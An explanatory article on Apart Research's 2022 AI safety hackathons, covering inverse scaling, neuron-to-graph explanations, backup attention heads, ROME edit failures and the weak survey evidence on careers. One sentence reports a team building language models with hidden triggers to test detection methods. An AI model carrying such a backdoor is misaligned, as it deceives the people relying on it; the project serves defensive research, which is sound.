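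Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, soon ran a related comparison on Google's PaLM models. They put the same extra demonstration in both versions of the prompt but included written reasoning in only one. With the reasoning, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 90.8% for a model with 62 billion parameters, and from 86.7% to 97.1% for one with 540 billion. An 8-billion-parameter model went from 14% to 56.5%, which is only slightly better than guessing. It had apparently stopped following the misleading pattern but still could not work out the bets. These results support the hackathon team's conclusion for larger models, although Wei, Kim and colleagues did not test the random string.

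The team had found a real weakness in GPT-3 and an easy way to reduce it, but later models mostly overcame the weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published less than six months after the hackathon, used hindsight neglect as an example of a trend that GPT-4 had reversed. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% with GPT-4. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested models that reason at length before answering, and most of them were almost perfect on the task, however long they reasoned.

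### The reported effect on careers

Kran reported that participants' probability of working in alignment rose by 12.5% on average. It is unclear whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. For someone who began at 20%, the first would mean a rise to 32.5% and the second a rise to 22.5%.

Even on the more generous reading, this is weak evidence. At most 15 people answered, and Kran did not report how many did or how much their answers varied. If three of 15 people had each gone up by 62.5 points and the rest had not changed, the average increase would still be 12.5 points. There was also no control group, such as the 14 people who signed up but did not take part. Participants were giving predictions about their own futures to the people who had just organised the event, when enthusiasm was probably at its highest.

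Apart Research later reported a 9.15% increase based on its hackathon surveys, again without specifying whether it meant percentage points. In the discussion of that funding request, Kran acknowledged that Apart had lacked the capacity to track everyone's career.

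## What came out of the interpretability and AI testing hackathons?

Apart's second hackathon, on 11–13 November 2022, was much bigger than the first. It focused on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Apart ran it with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who gave a 90-minute opening talk and helped judge the entries. People took part online and at sites in Paris, London, Aarhus, Tallinn and Atlanta. Apart counted 147 sign-ups and 25 entries from about 70 people, so roughly half of those who signed up submitted work, as at the first event. Prizes totaled $2,200.

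A third hackathon, on AI testing, followed five weeks later. The November hackathon had more lasting results. Two of its four winning projects became research papers.

### How Apart chose the winners

In November, participants rated one another's work on five criteria similar to the first event's, and Nanda and Kran then picked the winners. Participants had to rate five assigned projects before they could choose others, which made it harder to rate only their friends. It is unclear how much these ratings influenced the judges.

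Apart reported 1,085 ratings, but its itch.io page for the event, *The Interpretability Hackathon*, lists only 217. The larger figure is exactly five times the smaller, presumably because it counts each criterion separately. The 217 reviews come to about nine per project. If all 70 submitters had rated their five projects, there would have been 350 reviews, so many probably rated fewer or none.

Nine reviews are still much better than one, because a single judge's standards can shift. Tim Schipper judged eight reports at an Apart event in September 2026 and ran a script to check for such a shift. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) gives the average presentation score as 2.50 out of 5 for the first four reports and 3.25 for the last four. Better reports could have explained the rise, but Schipper reread the first four and decided that two of the scores had been too harsh.

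### Finding out what activates a neuron

Three of the winning projects studied transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its neurons are units that each produce a number, called an activation, for every token. Researchers often try to work out what a neuron responds to by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

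These texts can be long, and it is hard to see which part matters. Alex Foote wrote a program that removed words from the key sentence until it had the shortest text that still produced a similar activation. The program then used BERT, a model that fills in missing words, to replace each word with likely alternatives, and measured the activation again. One neuron responded to the code for a figure in a scientific paper. Some altered versions still gave an activation of 2.90, while others, including one without the opening full stop and bracket, gave 0.05 or less.

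Nanda called the project "really awesome" but pointed out a mistake. The model processes text from left to right, so a neuron's activation on a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Removing or changing later words is therefore uninformative. In Foote's own example, four of the altered versions differed from one another only in their last few characters, and all scored exactly 2.90.

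Nanda also offered to discuss turning the program into a proper tool, and became a co-author of the papers that followed. *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) corrected the mistake. Its method finds the token with the highest activation and drops the sentences after it. It also cuts everything before that token, then adds earlier tokens back one at a time until the activation reaches half its original value. Next it masks each remaining token to measure how far the activation falls, and tries substitutes. Finally, it combines the results into a graph of the token sequences that activate the neuron. Researchers can measure how good this explanation is by using the graph to predict activations on new text.

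A month later, in *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) reported building graphs for all 18,432 neurons of a six-layer model in about 48 hours on one graphics processor. They built each graph from ten texts and tested it on ten others. In the first layer, the graphs predicted an average of 84% of the strong activations, and 67% of their predictions were correct. In the last layer, these figures fell to 68% and 38%. A simple list of tokens that had previously activated the neuron caught slightly more of the strong activations, but only 45% of its predictions were correct in the first layer and 20% in the last.

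The method did worse in later layers because neurons there tend to respond to more abstract ideas, which a graph of exact tokens captures poorly. The test was also fairly easy, because it used only the texts that activated each neuron most strongly and a type of model whose neurons are unusually easy to interpret.

Researchers outside Apart nevertheless used the tool. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an improved version in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) to study sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They wanted to detect explanations that were too broad. In an earlier study, a feature had responded to "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the explanation that it responded to every "stop" still scored well. Checking for such errors with GPT-4 was extremely expensive,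 and they described N2G as "substantially less expressive but much cheaper". In 2026, *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* applied N2G to features from the steps of a model's reasoning.

That is impressive for an idea from one weekend, though the graphs, predictions and correction all came in the following months, with help from more experienced researchers.

### Attention heads that replace other heads

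An attention head is a part of a transformer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. To find out what a head does, researchers often disable it and see what changes. Disabling a component this way is called ablation, and it usually involves replacing the component's output with something else.

Earlier research on GPT-2 had studied sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to". Certain attention heads copy the correct name, Anna, into the output. When researchers disabled them, other heads, known as backup heads, did much of the copying instead. This makes ablation, the method of disabling a component to see what it does, harder to interpret, because a component that the model normally relies on can look unimportant when it is disabled.

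Lucas Jun Koba Sato, a prizewinner at the first hackathon, worked with Gabe Mukobi and Mishika Govil to test whether the backups depended on how the original heads were disabled. They tried different replacement outputs and saw similar behaviour each time. They also found "backup backup heads", which stand in for the backup heads. Nanda found this hilarious and fascinating, but most wanted to know why the heads reacted this way. One suggestion was to replace a head's output with its average over many sentences containing different names.

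The project does not seem to have become a paper, but other researchers made progress on the same subject. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes similar compensation when models recall facts. *Copy Suppression* (2023) provides part of the explanation Nanda wanted. Some heads normally suppress a name the model is about to repeat, and they do so less when the name-copying heads are removed, but the backup heads work differently.

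Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that several families of models compensate for disabled heads on ordinary text, but incompletely and by amounts that vary greatly from token to token. They also found that setting a head's output to zero can disrupt a step in which the model rescales its internal signals, and this rescaling can make up for the missing head. Disabling a helpful head this way sometimes raised the model's score for the correct token. The method of ablation can therefore matter, even if it made little difference on the hackathon team's one task.

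### The Louvre in Rome

Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and two teammates examined ROME, a method from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) that changes a fact in a language model by altering a single layer. They used it to change the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome in a model. The edited model then completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". The team called this problem "loud facts".

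The edits also did not carry over to obvious consequences. The model did not infer that the Louvre was in Italy. When the team edited it so that Michelle Obama was married to Trump, it did not infer that Trump was married to her.

ROME's developers had tested for side effects with a measure called specificity, which uses prompts about related subjects, such as other places in Paris. These prompts miss the problem because they do not mention the Louvre. The team proposed a harder measure, Specificity+, and expected it to expose loud facts. Nanda called the work a "clever minimal example" of a gap in the test and wanted to see it written up, but noted that ROME's tests were better than those in other papers. Nanda's main doubt was about model editing in general, since it is much easier to make a model give a new answer in one setting than to change the fact properly without harming the model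 elsewhere.

The following May, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues carried out the harder test in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023). They put the edited fact in front of each prompt, as in "The Louvre is in Rome. The Eiffel Tower is in", and counted how often the model still gave the correct answer a higher probability than the one from the edit. The table gives their results for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

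| Editing method | Original test | Harder test | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 63% | 20 points |
| Ordinary retraining, limited to one layer | 79% | 54% | 25 points |
| MEMIT, an extension of ROME to several layers | 82% | 40% | 42 points |
| ROME | 79% | 33% | 46 points |

Even the unedited model did 20 points worse, possibly because language models tend to repeat what they have just read. So the edit itself accounts for roughly 26 of ROME's 46 points. On the harder test, ordinary retraining also moved ahead of both specialised methods. But retraining has other weaknesses, and its edits are less likely to hold when the question is reworded.

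This score compares only two answers, so it would miss an edit that made "Vatican" much more likely. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore added a measure that covers every possible next token:

NKL = Σ P(w) × log(P(w) / P*(w))

P(w) is the probability of token w before the edit and P*(w) is its probability afterwards. The sum is zero if the edit changed nothing and increases with the difference between the two sets of predictions. For ROME on GPT-J, the sum was about five times as high on the new prompts as on the old ones.

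The problem was real, but the paper does not seem to have changed how most researchers test edits. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues found that the usual tests still barely detected side effects. When they varied the strength of a safeguard against side effects by a factor of 10,000, the usual scores on one standard dataset moved by less than 3 points, while scores that compared the model before and after the edit moved by 26 to 29. They used a measure similar to NKL as a baseline but did not cite the Apart paper.

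Apart also gained one of its leaders, Hoelscher-Obermaier, from this project. His forum profile lists a job as Apart's co-director and research lead, and Apart now describes him as a research advisor.

### Concepts in Connect Four

The fourth winning team, of six people, trained a network to play Connect Four and studied it. People have worked out rules for perfect play, so the team could check whether the network represented the board using the same concepts. They used TCAV, which tests for a consistent difference between a network's activity on examples with a concept and its activity on examples without it.

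The team reported finding both simple and complex concepts and said this had helped them play better against the network. Nanda liked the choice of a small, solved game but thought they hadn't made much progress, perhaps because TCAV is difficult to use. Such a result also doesn't show whether the network uses a concept to choose its moves, since it may only contain information from which a researcher can recover the concept.

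### The AI testing hackathon

The third event, on 16–18 December, was about half the size. Apart Research reported 63 sign-ups, 34 people who submitted work and 11 final entries, and again paid out $2,200. People took part online and at sites in Paris, Mexico City, Aarhus, Oxford and the Netherlands. Kran judged the entries with Haydn Belfield, who had opened the event with a talk on AI governance. They ranked the projects separately and found they agreed on the top four and the honourable mention.

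Apart withheld one entry because it contained potentially dangerous information. It did not describe the entry. In a 2023 funding request, Apart said it had dealt with two major cases of this kind across 13 hackathons.

In one winning project, Agatha Duzan, Matthieu David and Jonathan Claybrough tested Contrast-Consistent Search on moral questions. This method tries to extract information from a language model's internal activity instead of relying on its answers. It presents a statement once as true and once as false, then looks for a pattern in the activity that gives the two versions opposite, confident scores. The scores fell into two separate groups on clear-cut cases but spread across the middle on ambiguous ones.

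The team concluded that the method worked well for ambiguity. But they had already used the clear-cut cases to find the pattern, while the ambiguous cases were new, so the scores might have spread out because the examples were unfamiliar. Testing new clear-cut cases as well would have settled this.

Foote won again, with a project on how language models learn. Researchers usually judge a model by its average loss at the end of training, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. Foote sorted tokens into groups and tracked each group's loss throughout training. At one point the average loss rose sharply while the loss for a small set of tokens fell. The judges thought the method could help interpretability researchers decide where to look. Of the other two winning teams, one searched for tasks on which larger versions of GPT-3 do worse, and the other built language models with hidden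 triggers for testing detection methods.

The honourable mention went to "This is Fine(-tuning)", a proposed benchmark for resistance to bad data. It trains a model further on wrong answers and measures how quickly its performance drops; a slower drop is better. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this rewards slow learning of any kind. A model that always answered "42" would get the top score, because no amount of bad data could change it. The commenter suggested training the model on good and bad data separately and comparing how much it learned from each. A model that learned nothing from either would then no longer stand out.

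### The surveys

After the November hackathon, 28 people answered Apart's survey. On average, their estimated chance of working on interpretability rose from 52.5% to 60%. After the December hackathon, Apart reported a rise of 10 percentage points in participants' estimated chance of working on AI safety, but did not say how many people had answered. Asked how likely they were to recommend the events, participants gave an average score of 9 out of 10 for November and 8 for December.

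Only about 40% of the November submitters answered, and people who enjoyed a hackathon are probably more likely to fill in its survey. If the event had made no difference to the other 42 or so, the average rise across all submitters would be 3 points, not 7.5. The starting figure also suggests that many respondents were already seriously considering the field. Their answers were predictions made just after the event, as in the first hackathon's survey, and Apart published no follow-up. Foote's papers and Hoelscher-Obermaier's job are better evidence that the hackathons could change someone's path, but they cover only two people out of about 100 submissions by individuals across both events.

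### What the hackathons became

Apart made these weekends its main way of finding researchers, but its finances remained fragile. In 2025, it appealed for $954,800 to fund a year's work, including eight full-time staff, and warned that its money would run out in June. It survived with a smaller team. By that November, it counted 45 hackathons, more than 5,000 participants, 485 reports, 22 peer-reviewed papers and 30 people placed in jobs at other organisations. Submitted projects have since passed 1,700. The September 2026 event had 971 sign-ups and 234 entries, though Schipper thought only two of the eight reports he reviewed were sound. Jaime Raldúa Veuthey now runs Apart, Kran sits on its board, and its own researchers concentrate on harmful manipulation by AI. Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), which opens on 11 December with $8,000 in cash prizes, is about how to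 tell AI agents that act on their own from those that people are steering.
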